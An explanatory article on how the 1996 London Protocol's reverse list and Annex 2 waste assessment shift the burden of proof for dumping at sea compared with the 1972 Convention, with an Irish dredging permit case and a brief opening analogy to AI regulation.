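# Reverse listing and the burden of proof in the 1996 London Protocol, and what it suggests for AI

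## What did the 1996 London Protocol change?

The London Protocol is an international treaty that restricts the dumping of waste at sea. Governments adopted it on 7 November 1996 to modernise and eventually replace the London Convention of 1972. The Convention relied mainly on a prohibition list of things nobody may dump, and governments could permit the dumping of anything else. The Protocol generally prohibits dumping, with a short "reverse list" of the kinds of waste for which a government may consider giving a permit.

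Legislators who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. They can require developers to show that a system is safe before training or releasing it, or they can leave regulators to show that it does harm. Governments have tried versions of both approaches in the two treaties on dumping waste at sea.

### What counts as dumping

In both treaties, "dumping" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1977), the original text of the 1972 treaty, defines it as the deliberate disposal at sea of waste from vessels, aircraft, platforms or other structures at sea, or of the vessels and structures themselves. This covers a barge crew that empties a hold of sludge into the sea and an owner who scuttles an old ship to get rid of it. The definition excludes sewage piped from land, waste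 from a vessel's normal operation, and waste that comes directly from exploring for or extracting seabed minerals. It also excludes placing an object in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, as long as this is not contrary to the treaty's aims.

The Protocol's definition of dumping, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016), is a little wider. It adds storing waste in the seabed, and abandoning or toppling platforms on site solely to dispose of them. It keeps the main exclusions. Under either treaty, the rules cover a factory's waste only if it goes out to sea by ship or a similar route, not if it runs down a pipe from the shore.

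### The three tiers of the 1972 Convention

The Convention came out of a conference that the United Kingdom called in London in November 1972. It entered into force on 30 August 1975, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has administered it since 1977, according to IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*. States bound by the treaty are called Contracting Parties, and they make decisions at regular Consultative Meetings.

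Article IV divided all waste into three tiers. The strictest was Annex I, the prohibition list, often called the black list. In the United Nations text, it listed organohalogen compounds (a family that includes DDT and many other persistent chemicals), mercury, cadmium, persistent plastics, crude oil and several other oils, high-level radioactive waste, and materials made for chemical and biological warfare. Outside emergencies, no authority could permit anyone to dump these. The ban exempted substances that the sea quickly renders harmless, provided they did not taint seafood or endanger health. It also exempted sewage sludge and dredged mud that contained only traces of the banned chemicals.

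Annex II, the grey list, covered substances "requiring special care". It included wastes with significant amounts of arsenic, lead, copper, zinc, cyanides, fluorides or pesticides not covered by Annex I. It also included the less dangerous radioactive wastes, as well as scrap metal and other bulky objects that might obstruct fishing or navigation. Anyone who wanted to dump these needed a special permit, which an authority granted in advance in response to a specific application.

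Everything else needed a general permit. It also had to be granted in advance, but its definition omits the words about a specific application, so an authority could presumably cover a whole class of routine dumping with one permit.

All waste missing from the 1972 lists needed a prior general permit, though short accounts of the Protocol often give the impression that it could be dumped without one. An authority could issue either kind of permit only after "careful consideration" of the many factors in Annex III. These included the toxicity and persistence of the waste, whether it builds up in living things, the currents and the seabed at the site, the distance from spawning grounds, what others had already dumped there, and whether there was a practical way to deal with the waste on land. A conscientious authority that worked through these factors might well refuse a permit.

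Like the Protocol, the Convention formally began from a prohibition. Article IV opened by requiring parties to prohibit the dumping of any waste "in whatever form or condition", except as the three tiers provided. The general permit removed most of that prohibition's force, because it allowed parties to permit the dumping of any unlisted substance. The two treaties therefore differ mostly in how they treat waste that the drafters did not name.

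### The reverse list of 1996

Under Article 4.1 of the Protocol, Contracting Parties "shall prohibit the dumping of any wastes or other matter" apart from what Annex 1 lists, and whatever Annex 1 does list still requires a permit. (The numbering invites confusion. Annex I of the Convention lists what nobody may dump, and Annex 1 of the Protocol lists what somebody perhaps may.) As governments adopted it in 1996, the reverse list had seven categories:

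1. dredged material, which is the mud and sand that dredgers lift from harbours and shipping channels;
2. sewage sludge;
3. fish waste, including what is left over from industrial fish processing;
4. vessels, platforms and other structures at sea;
5. inert, inorganic geological material, such as clean rock;
6. organic material of natural origin;
7. bulky items made mainly of iron, steel, concrete and similarly harmless materials, where the only worry is physical impact and the waste arises somewhere, such as a small island with an isolated community, that has no practicable alternative to dumping.

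The parties have since changed the list. The version in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *London Convention and London Protocol* omits sewage sludge and includes carbon dioxide for storage beneath the seabed.

Most of the original seven wastes are bulky and familiar, several come from the sea, and none covers ordinary waste from a chemical plant. The annex's heading describes them only as wastes that "may be considered for dumping", so being listed does not amount to permission. Owners must first remove from ships and bulky items, as far as they can, anything that might float off or pollute. Material above a trivial level of radioactivity does not qualify. Each permit then depends on an assessment under Annex 2 that includes the alternatives to dumping, and any party can still ban a listed waste for itself.

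The Protocol also tightened some related rules. Article 5 bans all incineration at sea, meaning the burning of waste on a vessel or platform to dispose of it. Article 6 prohibits parties from allowing the export of waste to other countries for dumping or incineration. The exceptions for emergencies stayed much the same as in 1972.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, so the defendant goes free if the jury cannot tell what happened. The prosecution must also meet a high standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant carries the burden but usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.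 A legislature can change either the burden or the standard without changing the other.

The burden of proof matters most when little is known about a substance. If everyone knows that a substance is deadly, or that it is harmless, it makes little difference who has to prove it. If a substance is new and nobody has tested it, the side with the burden loses by default.

The Protocol's precautionary approach, in Article 3.1 of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, mainly affects the standard of proof. Parties must take preventative measures "when there is reason to believe" that waste entering the sea is likely to do harm, even if they have "no conclusive evidence to prove a causal relation" between the waste and its effects. A government therefore need not wait for proof that a particular sludge killed particular fish. The 1972 text has no such clause. Its preamble instead describes the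 sea's capacity to assimilate waste and render it harmless as "not unlimited".

However, Article 3.1 still requires a reason to believe that a waste is likely to cause harm. On its own, it would give a government no clear instruction to stop anyone from dumping a waste that had never been studied. The reverse list covers that case, because dumping a waste outside the list is illegal whether or not anyone suspects it is harmful.

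### A new waste from a factory

Suppose a factory near a port adopts a new process that produces several thousand tonnes a year of a residue no chemist has studied. As far as anyone knows, the residue contains nothing that either treaty lists. The owner wants to dump it at sea from a barge.

Under the original Convention, the owner needs a general permit from the national authority, which must consider the Annex III factors and will presumably ask the owner for data. But the wording on gaps in knowledge is weak. In the United Nations text, Parties "should consider whether an adequate scientific basis exists" for assessing the consequences. An authority could consider this, find the basis inadequate, and still lawfully issue or refuse the permit. In effect, the Convention left the burden of proof to each authority's discretion, and a government friendly to the factory could resolve every doubt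 in the owner's favour.

Other governments that feared the residue could each ban such dumping for themselves, but to stop it under the treaty they had to get the residue onto Annex I. That took a two-thirds majority of the parties present at a meeting, and amendments had to rest on "scientific or technical considerations". So the objectors needed evidence, and the factory could go on dumping while they gathered it. Even if the vote succeeded, a party could opt out by declaring within 100 days that it could not accept the amendment. *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, in the online maritime law library i-law, records that Japan made such a declaration against a set of annex amendments from 1980.

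In 1993 the parties amended Annex I to ban the dumping of industrial waste from 1 January 1996. The amended text, in the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, defines industrial waste as waste from manufacturing or processing. It exempts six categories that closely resemble the first six on the reverse list. The owner of this factory had therefore already lost the chance of a general permit under the Convention when governments adopted the Protocol, ten months after the ban took effect. The Protocol changed little for factory waste, but it changed more for new wastes from other sources. For example, a novel hospital waste that contained nothing on Annex I or Annex II could still qualify for a general permit under the amended Convention, but it cannot under the Protocol.

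Under the Protocol, the authority must refuse the factory owner's application because the residue belongs to no category in Annex 1, even if excellent studies show that it is harmless. The owner could argue that the residue is inert geological material or organic material of natural origin, and evidence about its composition would be relevant to that argument. If the argument fails, the authority can't approve the application unless Annex 1 is changed.

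Under Article 22, only a Contracting Party may propose an amendment, so the owner must first persuade a government to propose one. The other parties receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and two-thirds of those present and voting must approve it. They decide on scientific or technical grounds but may also consider legal, social and economic factors.

This amendment procedure is close to the Convention's but has the opposite effect. The Convention required two-thirds of the parties at a meeting to forbid dumping the residue, while the Protocol requires two-thirds to make it eligible for a permit. A minority large enough to block a vote therefore keeps the dumping illegal, where it once kept it legal. Parties can still opt out of changes, but a party that rejected a new ban under the Convention could carry on dumping, whereas one that rejects an addition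 to the Protocol's reverse list stays under the older, stricter list.

If the parties did add the residue, the owner would go back to the national authority for a permit, this time with an assessment under Annex 2. Under that annex, a waste "shall not be dumped" if it is so poorly characterised that nobody can properly assess its potential effects on health and the environment. Missing data therefore count against the person who wants to dump, whereas under the 1972 rules an authority only had to consider whether the science was adequate.

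None of this requires the owner to stop making the residue. Other laws still govern disposal on land or through a pipe from the shore, although Article 3.3 requires parties not to shift damage from one part of the environment to another.

### Two treaties in force at once

The Protocol entered into force on 24 March 2006, more than nine years after its adoption. It needed the consent of at least 26 states, including 15 parties to the Convention. IMO says the Protocol is meant to eventually replace the Convention, but that has not happened. Under Article 23, the Protocol supersedes the Convention only between states that are party to both. States that are party only to the Convention remain under the three tiers, as later meetings have amended them, and more states still belong to the Convention than to the Protocol.

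The United States ratified the Convention in 1974 and signed the Protocol in 1998, but it has never ratified the Protocol. It is therefore legally bound by the Convention rather than the Protocol, although according to the EPA it carries out most of the Protocol's provisions through a domestic statute, the Marine Protection, Research and Sanctuaries Act.

The rules for the factory owner depend first on where the barge is loaded, because under both treaties the country of loading issues the permit. Sending the residue to a port in a country that has not joined the Protocol would not reliably avoid the reverse list. Article 6 forbids parties to allow the export of waste for dumping, and if a ship registered in a Protocol state loads there, that state must decide on the permit under the Protocol's rules.

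## Why did governments reverse the list?

Governments reversed the list mostly for policy reasons. A working group compared the two kinds of list in 1994 and found no scientific or technical advantage in either. By then the parties had agreed to ban the dumping of industrial and radioactive waste, both of which the new list would leave out.

### Doubts about what the sea can absorb

The older approach to dumping relied on the sea's assimilative capacity, the amount of waste that regulators assume it can absorb without harm. In rough terms, an authority that accepts this idea can estimate how much of a substance the water can dilute or break down, subtract what already arrives from elsewhere, and permit dumping up to the remainder. To do this, it needs to know what the waste contains, what everyone else is adding, and how these substances behave in the sea.

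By 1990 the parties doubted that anyone knew this well enough. At their thirteenth Consultative Meeting they adopted IMO's *Resolution LDC.40(13)*, noting that the number and complexity of chemicals entering the environment made it "extremely difficult to determine the overall threat". They said their own controls had already shifted away from assumptions about assimilative capacity, towards "approaches based on precaution and prevention".

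The significance of this is limited. The passage about assimilative capacity is in the preamble, and the parties addressed their recommendations to the committee preparing the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development. They changed no permit rule. They cited a general deterioration of the marine environment but no measurement of damage from dumping, and they called pollution from land "the major threat". By their own account, even a complete ban on dumping would deal with only the smaller part of the problem.

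Their case for strictness had more to do with what happens on land. They wanted industry to adopt "clean production", which means choosing raw materials, products and processes that produce less hazardous waste. For the remaining waste, they wanted states to look for environmentally preferable alternatives on land, without moving the pollution somewhere else. In 1993 they wrote in IMO's *Resolution LC.48(16)* that prohibiting the dumping of harmful wastes "will encourage" cleaner production. A factory that can't dump waste at sea has to pay for treatment on land or make less waste.

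This argument works without proof that a particular bargeload kills fish. But it depends on the waste having somewhere else to go, and some countries had few facilities on land. That is presumably why the parties repeatedly raised technology transfer and help for developing countries in these resolutions.

According to the provisional agenda that the US official Craig Vogt sent out, the fourteenth meeting ran from 25 to 29 November 1991 and had a separate item on the precautionary approach. At the meeting, the parties adopted Resolution LDC.44(14), agreeing on a definition of the approach and on steps to put it into practice.

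Precaution alone does not require a reverse list. The parties could have kept the prohibition list and added substances to it sooner, on reasonable suspicion instead of proof. They did add to it in 1993, but the addition was much broader than another suspect chemical.

### The industrial waste ban came first

The parties had agreed in 1990, in a separate resolution, to stop dumping industrial waste by 31 December 1995. On 12 November 1993 the sixteenth Consultative Meeting wrote that deadline into Annex I through IMO's *Resolution LC.49(16)* (1993).

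Some governments had little left to give up. The parties noted in 1990 that members of the regional treaties for the Baltic and for the North Sea and north-east Atlantic had banned the dumping of industrial waste and sewage sludge or were phasing it out. Several countries had similar national laws. For these governments, a worldwide ban mainly meant that others would have to follow. In a 1993 resolution, the parties also noted two new regional treaties, agreed in 1992 for the north-east Atlantic and the Baltic, which were meant to introduce "new approaches and principles". The resolution did not specify a reverse list as one of these, so it shows that the negotiators were aware of the regional treaties but not that anyone copied the treaties' text.

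Most older entries in Annex I named substances, such as mercury and cadmium, and somebody had to find a substance dangerous before it was listed. The new ban covered factory waste whatever it contained. An authority needed to know where a residue came from, and had to consider its chemistry only if the owner claimed one of the six exemptions.

Those exemptions amounted to a small reverse list inside the prohibition list. Nobody could dump a factory's waste unless it fit one of them, and even then the owner had to comply with the rest of Annex I and with Annexes II and III.

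The parties tightened other provisions at the same meeting. They withdrew the exemption for industrial waste containing traces of certain banned chemicals, and moved beryllium, chromium, nickel and vanadium into the main group of substances on the grey list. They also reworded a grey-list entry to cover non-toxic materials that "may become harmful due to the quantities in which they are dumped". The drafters of that entry described a kind of harm instead of naming the materials.

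When negotiators drafted a reverse list in 1994, they built it from the six exemptions, which is why the Protocol's list resembles them so closely. But the 1993 exemptions for geological and organic material covered only "uncontaminated" material, and the Protocol's list omits that word, leaving contamination to the assessment under Annex 2. The Protocol's seventh category, for bulky items, has no counterpart among the exemptions.

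This history suggests that the reverse list began as a list of the dumping governments were not ready to give up. It was probably never a systematic attempt to identify the wastes that are safest in the sea. The history also makes the reversal look less drastic, since a government that had accepted the industrial waste ban already followed the rule "forbidden unless exempt" for factory waste.

### How the review opened the way

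The sixteenth meeting adopted bans on industrial waste, radioactive waste and incineration at sea. A group that the parties had set up to evaluate amendments had identified these subjects as urgent, and the parties could deal with them by changing the annexes. The group thought that some other proposals needed more careful study, as part of a thorough review of the whole treaty.

The parties agreed and, in their resolution on the review, published by IMO, asked for the amendment group to meet in 1994, 1995 and 1996, as appropriate, and for a special meeting or conference no later than 1996. They aimed to amend the Convention "through a single instrument".

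The review made a reverse list much easier to adopt, although the resolution did not mention one. The three tiers were in Article IV of the Convention, so the parties could not replace them just by adding a paragraph to an annex. Once they had decided to reopen the articles anyway, they could change the basic structure as part of the same package.

### The 1994 comparison

The 1994 working group on reverse listing compared the two kinds of list on burden of proof, flexibility, legislation, membership and perception. It found that neither had a scientific or technical advantage. We should expect this, despite the importance later accounts attach to the reversal, because a long enough prohibition list and a short enough reverse list could sort every known waste in the same way. They would differ only over wastes that nobody had listed, and there is little scientific evidence about a waste that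 nobody has studied. Someone still has to decide whether it is worse to dump a residue that turns out to be harmful or to pay to keep a harmless one out of the sea.

The Convention's Scientific Group, which advised the parties, likewise regarded the choice as one of policy. China recorded a reservation.

The five headings are mostly about law and politics. Flexibility, for example, depends heavily on how hard it is to amend the list, and a two-thirds rule slows changes to either kind of list.

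A country that had copied the 1972 tiers into a statute would need to rewrite it. If that work, or the loss of a cheap outlet for waste, kept a country from joining, the stricter treaty would not protect the sea from that country's dumping. This was a drawback to weigh against any gain from a stricter rule. The reverse list could look better even if authorities issued the same permits under both systems, because a ban with a few exceptions sounds stricter than a list of forbidden chemicals.

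The remaining heading, burden of proof, is also a legal matter. If neither list had a scientific advantage, any shift in the burden had to come from the rules attached to the list.

### The 1995 debate

When the parties debated the draft in 1995, opponents objected that the reverse list had no scientific case behind it, because no comparative analysis had favoured either kind of list. Supporters replied that the reverse list and the new assessment together would be stricter than the existing system.

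The objection was fair, and supporters did not fully answer it. They defended the reverse list and the demanding assessment as a package, but the parties could have kept a prohibition list and made the Annex III factors stricter. Still, the reverse list excludes wastes that nobody thought to include, which an assessment of listed wastes does not do. A stricter assessment alone would have left unfamiliar wastes to each authority's discretion.

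Japan remarked that, for the wastes that stayed on the list, the Action List was less stringent than the old annexes. An Action List is a national table of contaminant levels that an authority uses to sort wastes into acceptable, doubtful and unacceptable. The Convention itself contained the ban on mercury and cadmium, but each country sets the levels in its own Action List, so a lenient country could set them high.

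The original annex gave no figure for the traces it exempted in dredged mud and sewage sludge, so governments had some discretion under both systems, and the contrast is less one-sided than Japan suggested. But Japan was right that the Protocol could be stricter about which wastes qualify for a permit and more lenient about how contaminated those wastes may be.

The parties also argued about how firmly to word the precautionary approach. They compromised on a text under which states "shall apply" it where waste is "likely to cause harm". "Shall" makes the approach an obligation, and "likely" limits that obligation, since almost anything could conceivably cause some harm. Both phrases remain in Article 3.1 of the Protocol.

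Other disputes were about what belonged on the list. Sewage sludge was an obvious candidate for removal because several countries had already stopped dumping it. Vessels and platforms were also disputed, in the same year that Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. All three stayed on the list that governments adopted in November 1996, though the parties later removed sewage sludge.

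## What must an applicant show to get a dumping permit?

An applicant must describe the waste, look for ways to avoid dumping it, and predict its effects at the proposed dump site. Annex 2 of the Protocol sets out these steps in 18 paragraphs, which make up the Waste Assessment Framework. The applicant produces most of the evidence, and the national permitting authority decides whether it is good enough.

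The annex gives three grounds for turning an application down. In the treaty text held by the IEA Database Project, a University of Oregon collection of environmental agreements, they are:

1. Under paragraph 6, a permit "shall be refused" if the authority determines that there are appropriate opportunities to re-use, recycle or treat the waste, without "undue risks" to health or the environment and without "disproportionate costs".
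2. Under paragraph 7, a waste "shall not be dumped" if its description is too poor for a proper assessment of what it might do to health and the environment.
3. Under paragraph 14, a disposal option "should not be considered further" if there is too little information to determine its likely effects. A permit "should not be given" if a comparison of the options shows dumping to be less preferable.

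As in Article 3.1, "shall" creates an obligation, whereas "should" is normally only a recommendation. An authority must therefore refuse a permit when paragraph 6 or 7 applies, but refusal under paragraph 14 is only recommended. Article 4 makes this distinction slightly less clear, because it requires parties to ensure that their permits comply with Annex 2, including its recommendations. An authority that ignored paragraph 14 would presumably have to explain why, but could justify this more easily than ignoring paragraph 7. Paragraph 6 applies only once the authority has found that an alternative exists, a weakness that matters for the burden of proof.

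Ireland publishes its permit files, so we can follow a real application through these steps. In December 2019 the Drogheda Port Company, on Ireland's east coast, applied to dump up to 352,000 tonnes of dredged material a year in the Irish Sea for eight years. The port has to keep about 7 km of the Boyne estuary deep enough for ships, and storms repeatedly fill the entrance with sand. Ciara Maxwell, an inspector at Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, assessed the application and recommended a permit with conditions (Maxwell 2021, *Inspector's Report on a Dumping at Sea Permit Application*). Irish officials also apply a national statute and the guidelines of OSPAR, the regional treaty for the north-east Atlantic, so some details of the case don't come from Annex 2.

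### Preventing the waste

The annex starts with a waste prevention audit. The applicant should, "as appropriate", evaluate how much waste there is, how hazardous it is, where in the production process it arises, and whether the company could avoid making it. Ways to do so include reformulating the product, using cleaner technology, switching raw materials and recycling on site. A fish-processing company might have to explain why it can't change its production line to produce less waste.

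If the audit finds opportunities to prevent waste, the applicant "is expected to" draw up a prevention strategy with specific reduction targets and carry it out. No rule requires refusal after a poor audit. But decisions to issue or renew a permit "shall assure compliance" with any resulting reduction requirements, so a company that missed its targets could have trouble renewing. Under paragraph 1, a company with permission to dump must keep trying to reduce the need for it.

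Most of this makes little sense for a port, because dredged mud isn't a product it can reformulate. For dredged material and sewage sludge, paragraph 4 instead sets the goal of finding and controlling the sources of contamination. These are often factories, farms and storm drains that the port doesn't own, so it depends on other agencies to control them. In the meantime, it may use special techniques to dispose of contaminated mud at sea or on land. The London Convention and Protocol's *Revised Specific Guidelines for Assessment of Dredged Material* (2013) also encourage ports to dredge less, for example by surveying channels more accurately and building structures that keep silt out of them.

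### Alternatives to dumping

The application then "shall demonstrate" that the applicant has given appropriate consideration to a hierarchy of options. In order of increasing environmental impact, these are re-use, off-site recycling, destruction of the hazardous constituents, treatment to reduce or remove them, and disposal on land, into the air or in water.

Dumping and landfill share the lowest rank among the options for handling waste. The refusal rule in paragraph 6 covers re-use, recycling and treatment but does not mention other forms of disposal, so if the only alternative is a landfill with space, the authority doesn't have to refuse the permit on that ground. It should compare the risks of the landfill with those of dumping, and the comparison may favour either one.

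The Protocol also does not define "disproportionate costs". If a wealthy port and a poor one faced the same bill for treating the same mud, their authorities could reasonably reach different decisions.

The port at Drogheda had looked into alternatives for decades, including beach nourishment, land reclamation, new wetlands, topsoil and bricks. It proposed to bring ashore up to 60,000 cubic metres of clean sand a year for concrete and road building. It concluded that dumping was the only suitable option for the wet mud from the channel and berths, on environmental, economic, logistical and amenity grounds. Maxwell accepted this but added a condition that the port keep investigating other uses and report on them every year.

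The company that wanted to dump the mud therefore supplied the evidence that the mud had no better use. Maxwell's discussion of the alternatives contains no cost figures, so an outsider can't tell whether re-use was prohibitively expensive or only somewhat more expensive than dumping.

### Describing the waste

The annex puts prevention and alternatives first, but the training steps in IMO's *Waste Assessment Guidance* begin with characterisation, the detailed description of the waste. This order is more practical because it is hard to find a use for waste without knowing what is in it. Paragraph 7 of the annex also makes the description a precondition for considering alternatives.

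The applicant must supply a description of the waste. It "shall take into account" the waste's origin, amount, form and average composition, its physical, chemical and biological properties, and its toxicity. It must also cover how long the waste persists and whether it builds up in living things or sediment. The Irish EPA's *Dumping at Sea Permit Application Form*, for instance, has separate sections for the analysis of the material, the alternatives to dumping and the loading operation.

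*Guidelines for the Assessment of Dredge Material for Disposal in Irish Waters* (Cronin, McGovern and colleagues, 2006) has the Marine Institute, the state's marine research body, select the sampling locations. This guards against the risk that an applicant might avoid the dirtiest part of the harbour. The guidelines call for at least three samples for a project of up to 25,000 cubic metres, and between seven and fifteen for one of 100,000 to 500,000. Drogheda planned its sampling in consultation with the Institute and took fifteen samples, the top of the range for a single year's dredging there. The agency also sent the port three formal notices during the assessment, presumably to ask for more information, and the port answered each one.

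Under the 2013 guidelines, dredged material may be exempt from full chemical and biological testing if strong evidence shows it is uncontaminated and it meets at least one of three conditions: it comes from a site well away from pollution, consists mostly of sand, gravel or rock, or comes from previously undisturbed geological material. Irish projects under 5,000 cubic metres may need no analysis at all. Authorities therefore read paragraph 7 as requiring enough information to assess the waste, which the history of the site can sometimes provide.

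Chemical analysis is also limited because a laboratory finds only the substances it looks for, and Cronin and colleagues concede that nobody can anticipate every chemical that may cause problems in future. Toxicity tests help because animals react to the combined effect of every contaminant they can absorb, including those nobody measured. In one common test, technicians keep amphipods, small shrimp-like crustaceans, in the sediment for ten days and count the survivors. As a rough guide in Ireland, deaths below 20 per cent suggest no substantial risk, and deaths above 80 per cent mean the sediment is acutely toxic. The Irish guidelines list separate tests for slower harm, such as damage to reproduction, which a ten-day survival test can miss.

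### The Action List

Every Contracting Party "shall" develop a national Action List for screening wastes. The list must have an upper level, which should be low enough to avoid acute or chronic effects on human health and on sensitive marine organisms. It may also have a lower level. With both in place, there are three possible outcomes:

- Waste above the upper level "shall not be dumped", unless management techniques or processes make it acceptable.
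- Waste between the levels needs a more detailed assessment before anyone can decide whether it is suitable.
- Waste below the lower level "should be considered to be of little environmental concern".

The upper level is therefore a bar to dumping in addition to the three grounds for refusal, but it has an exception.

The Irish list covers eight metals and several groups of industrial chemicals. These are some of the levels that Cronin and colleagues proposed, in milligrams per kilogram of dry sediment:

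| Contaminant | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 60 | 218 |
| Copper | 40 | 110 |
| Zinc | 160 | 410 |
| Cadmium | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Mercury | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Tributyltin and dibutyltin (from ship paint) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For most metals, the lower level is based on sediment from places around the Irish coast that were remote from pollution. It is the concentration that 95 per cent of those results fell below, so about one clean sample in twenty will exceed the level for a given metal. The upper levels are meant to mark the point where harm to marine life becomes likely. Ireland had no suitable data of its own for these, so they are based mainly on American studies that matched sediment chemistry to biological effects.

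Ireland's lower levels for arsenic and nickel also came from American data, and they did not fit the natural background in Irish sediment. Mud could fail the screening because of the local geology. The Irish agency replaced these levels with higher ones in 2018, and the Marine Institute's *Addendum to 2006 Guidelines* (2019) explains the change. Ireland could make this correction without a vote of the other parties to the Protocol.

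Countries also differ in how they use the numbers. The London Convention and Protocol's *Guidance for the Development of Action Lists and Action Levels* describes a simple pass/fail method, in which a load fails if any one contaminant exceeds its upper benchmark. It also describes more complex rules, such as one that fails a load if one persistent organic chemical or two metals exceed their benchmarks. Authorities can also weigh the chemistry together with toxicity tests and other evidence, as Britain does, according to the Marine Management Organisation (MMO), which licenses the disposal of dredged material off England. The same mud could therefore pass in one country and fail in another, even if their tables were identical. In 2020 the treaty parties approved interim levels for countries that do not yet have their own.

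### Three samples of harbour mud

Suppose a port in Ireland tests three samples for lead and gets 45, 90 and 300 milligrams per kilogram. These readings are invented, but the levels of 60 and 218 are real, and Irish ports have had results below, between and above those levels.

The sample with 45 milligrams is below the lower level. If its other contaminants are also low, Irish officials put it in Class 1 and treat it as essentially clean. At Drogheda, 14 of the 15 samples were in this class for lead. The port still has to pass the alternatives test, and clean sediment is the easiest kind to re-use. Clean sand can therefore be harder to get a permit for than slightly contaminated mud, because under the Irish guidelines a permit is unlikely for clean sand or gravel that could be used nearby, for example in building work or coastal defence.

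The sample with 90 milligrams is in Class 2, between the levels. Drogheda's remaining sample, DP11, was in this class. It came from a basin where ships turn, and its lead, zinc and cadmium were somewhat above their lower levels. The Marine Institute was consulted and did not object to dumping. It recommended that the port dredge the basin first, mix the mud in the barge with clean sediment from further down the river, and dump it in 14 metres of water, where later loads would bury it. Maxwell wrote this sequence into the conditions of the recommended permit.

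Mixing lowers the concentration of lead but leaves the total amount unchanged. Burial probably does more good, because it separates the contaminated mud from the water and from most animals on the seabed. The decision seems reasonable because the readings were only slightly above the lower level, but it rested on expert judgement, as the Action List had no instructions for handling DP11.

The sample with 300 milligrams is in Class 3, above the upper level, and the port can't simply dump it. Cronin and colleagues describe an unnamed port that wanted to dredge 250,000 tonnes of sediment from a disused berth. Tests found pockets of lead above the upper level, probably left over from old export cargoes, and high levels of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of chemicals found in oil and soot. Officials were then using an earlier, provisional set of levels. In the amphipod tests, up to 100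 per cent of the animals died.

Further sampling narrowed the problem to an area of 105 by 60 metres, where the silt was at most 1.2 metres thick. The port kept about 6,300 cubic metres out of the sea. It dug a pit under the berth, put the contaminated silt in it and covered it with clean material to a planned depth of two metres. Because the extra tests had shown where the contamination was, the port was then able to dump the remaining clean sediment at sea.

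The Irish EPA's *Application for a Waste Licence from Port of Cork Company* (2016) describes a plan to reuse sediment instead of dumping it. The plan concerned 45,000 cubic metres of sediment from the inner harbour at Bantry, a town in south-west Ireland. A small number of samples exceeded the upper limits, and the sediment was judged unsuitable for dumping. The company applied for a waste licence to mix all the fine sediment with cement and use it, together with the coarser material, to extend the quay and build a new amenity area.

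Contaminated mud can still qualify for a dumping permit under the exception for management techniques. One such technique is capping, in which a crew places the mud on the seabed or in a pit and covers it with clean sediment. Dublin Port first received permission in 2007 to cap contaminated sediment on a level seabed (Irish EPA, 2017). The 2013 guidelines describe capping as common and successful, but engineers have to design for tides, storm surges and high waves because the contaminants remain underneath.

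### Choosing a site and predicting the effects

The applicant must also provide information about the proposed dump site. Under paragraph 11 this "shall include" the character of the water and seabed, other uses of the area, how much the dumping would add to the substances already arriving there, and economic and operational feasibility. An unsuitable site can lead to refusal later, when the authority compares the options, though it is not a separate ground for refusal. Under the Irish guidelines, sediment that is acceptable at one site may be prohibited at a more sensitive one.

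In Ireland, an applicant proposing a new dumping site must provide surveys of currents, seabed life and archaeology, while recent reports may be enough for an existing site. This gives ports a good reason to keep using existing sites. Drogheda, for example, proposed two established sites about 4 km offshore.

All this information should lead to an "Impact Hypothesis", a concise statement of the expected consequences of disposal at sea or on land. It should define the nature, scale and duration of the effects, using "reasonably conservative assumptions". Under the 2013 guidelines, it should also be detailed enough to leave no doubt about what to measure, where and when.

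The Drogheda file contains a prediction of roughly this kind, although it concerns dredging rather than dumping. In computer simulations of dredging at the river entrance, the cloud of stirred-up sediment stayed below 80 milligrams per litre, except right around the dredger, and did not approach the area where little terns nest. A survey boat could check both claims. A vaguer statement, such as "no significant impact is likely", would be much harder to prove wrong.

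The authority should then compare dumping with the other options on human health risks, environmental costs, hazards such as accidents, economics, and the loss of future uses. The authority therefore considers cost twice, first in paragraph 6's test for disproportionate costs and again in this comparison. The annex doesn't assign weights to the factors, so an authority could give cost a lot of weight or a little.

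Paragraph 14 applies at this stage, and its softer wording matters most when information is missing. For example, a port might have tested its mud thoroughly but want to dump it at a site where nobody has measured the currents. Its description of the waste would satisfy paragraph 7, but the likely effects of dumping would still be unknown. In that case, the annex says only that the option "should" go no further. The 2013 guidelines are slightly firmer. They call for enough information to determine the effects "with confidence", including possible long-term harm, although their preface says they do not make the regime more restrictive.

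### Permit conditions, monitoring and review

Each assessment should end with a statement that supports either issuing or refusing the permit. The authority should issue a permit only when all the impact evaluations are complete and it has set the monitoring requirements. The permit must specify the types and sources of the material, the site, the method of dumping, and the requirements for monitoring and reporting. By granting it, the authority accepts the predicted changes within the site's boundaries.

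Compliance monitoring checks that the permit holder dumps the right material, in the right quantity, at the right place and by the right method. Field monitoring checks whether the predictions were correct, usually by taking samples at and around the site. The annex does not specify who must do this work. Article 9 makes each state responsible for monitoring the condition of the sea, alone or with others, and permits can assign much of the routine work to the holder. For example, a recent Irish permit from the EPA (2025) has separate schedules for emission limits, monitoring and an annual environmental report.

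Field surveys often start from the assumption that dumping has caused no significant change and then look for evidence against it, but a survey with too few samples may miss a change that has occurred. The 2013 guidelines state that even the most comprehensive Impact Hypothesis will leave out some possible effects. Monitoring that tests only its predictions could miss those effects.

Authorities "should" review permits at regular intervals in light of monitoring results, and may then continue, modify or revoke them. The annex sets no fixed interval, so how often a permit is reviewed depends largely on the conditions each authority writes into it.

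Maxwell's conditions for Drogheda were fairly demanding. The port could not use the dump site nearer the beaches during the bathing season. Of the 352,000 tonnes a year, 160,000 were a reserve for storms and other surprises, which the port could use only if depth surveys showed that ships needed the room. The port also had to test the sediment again every three years and get the agency's agreement to the results before loading more. If the mud had become too contaminated, the agency could stop the dumping by withholding its agreement, even if the permit had years left to run.

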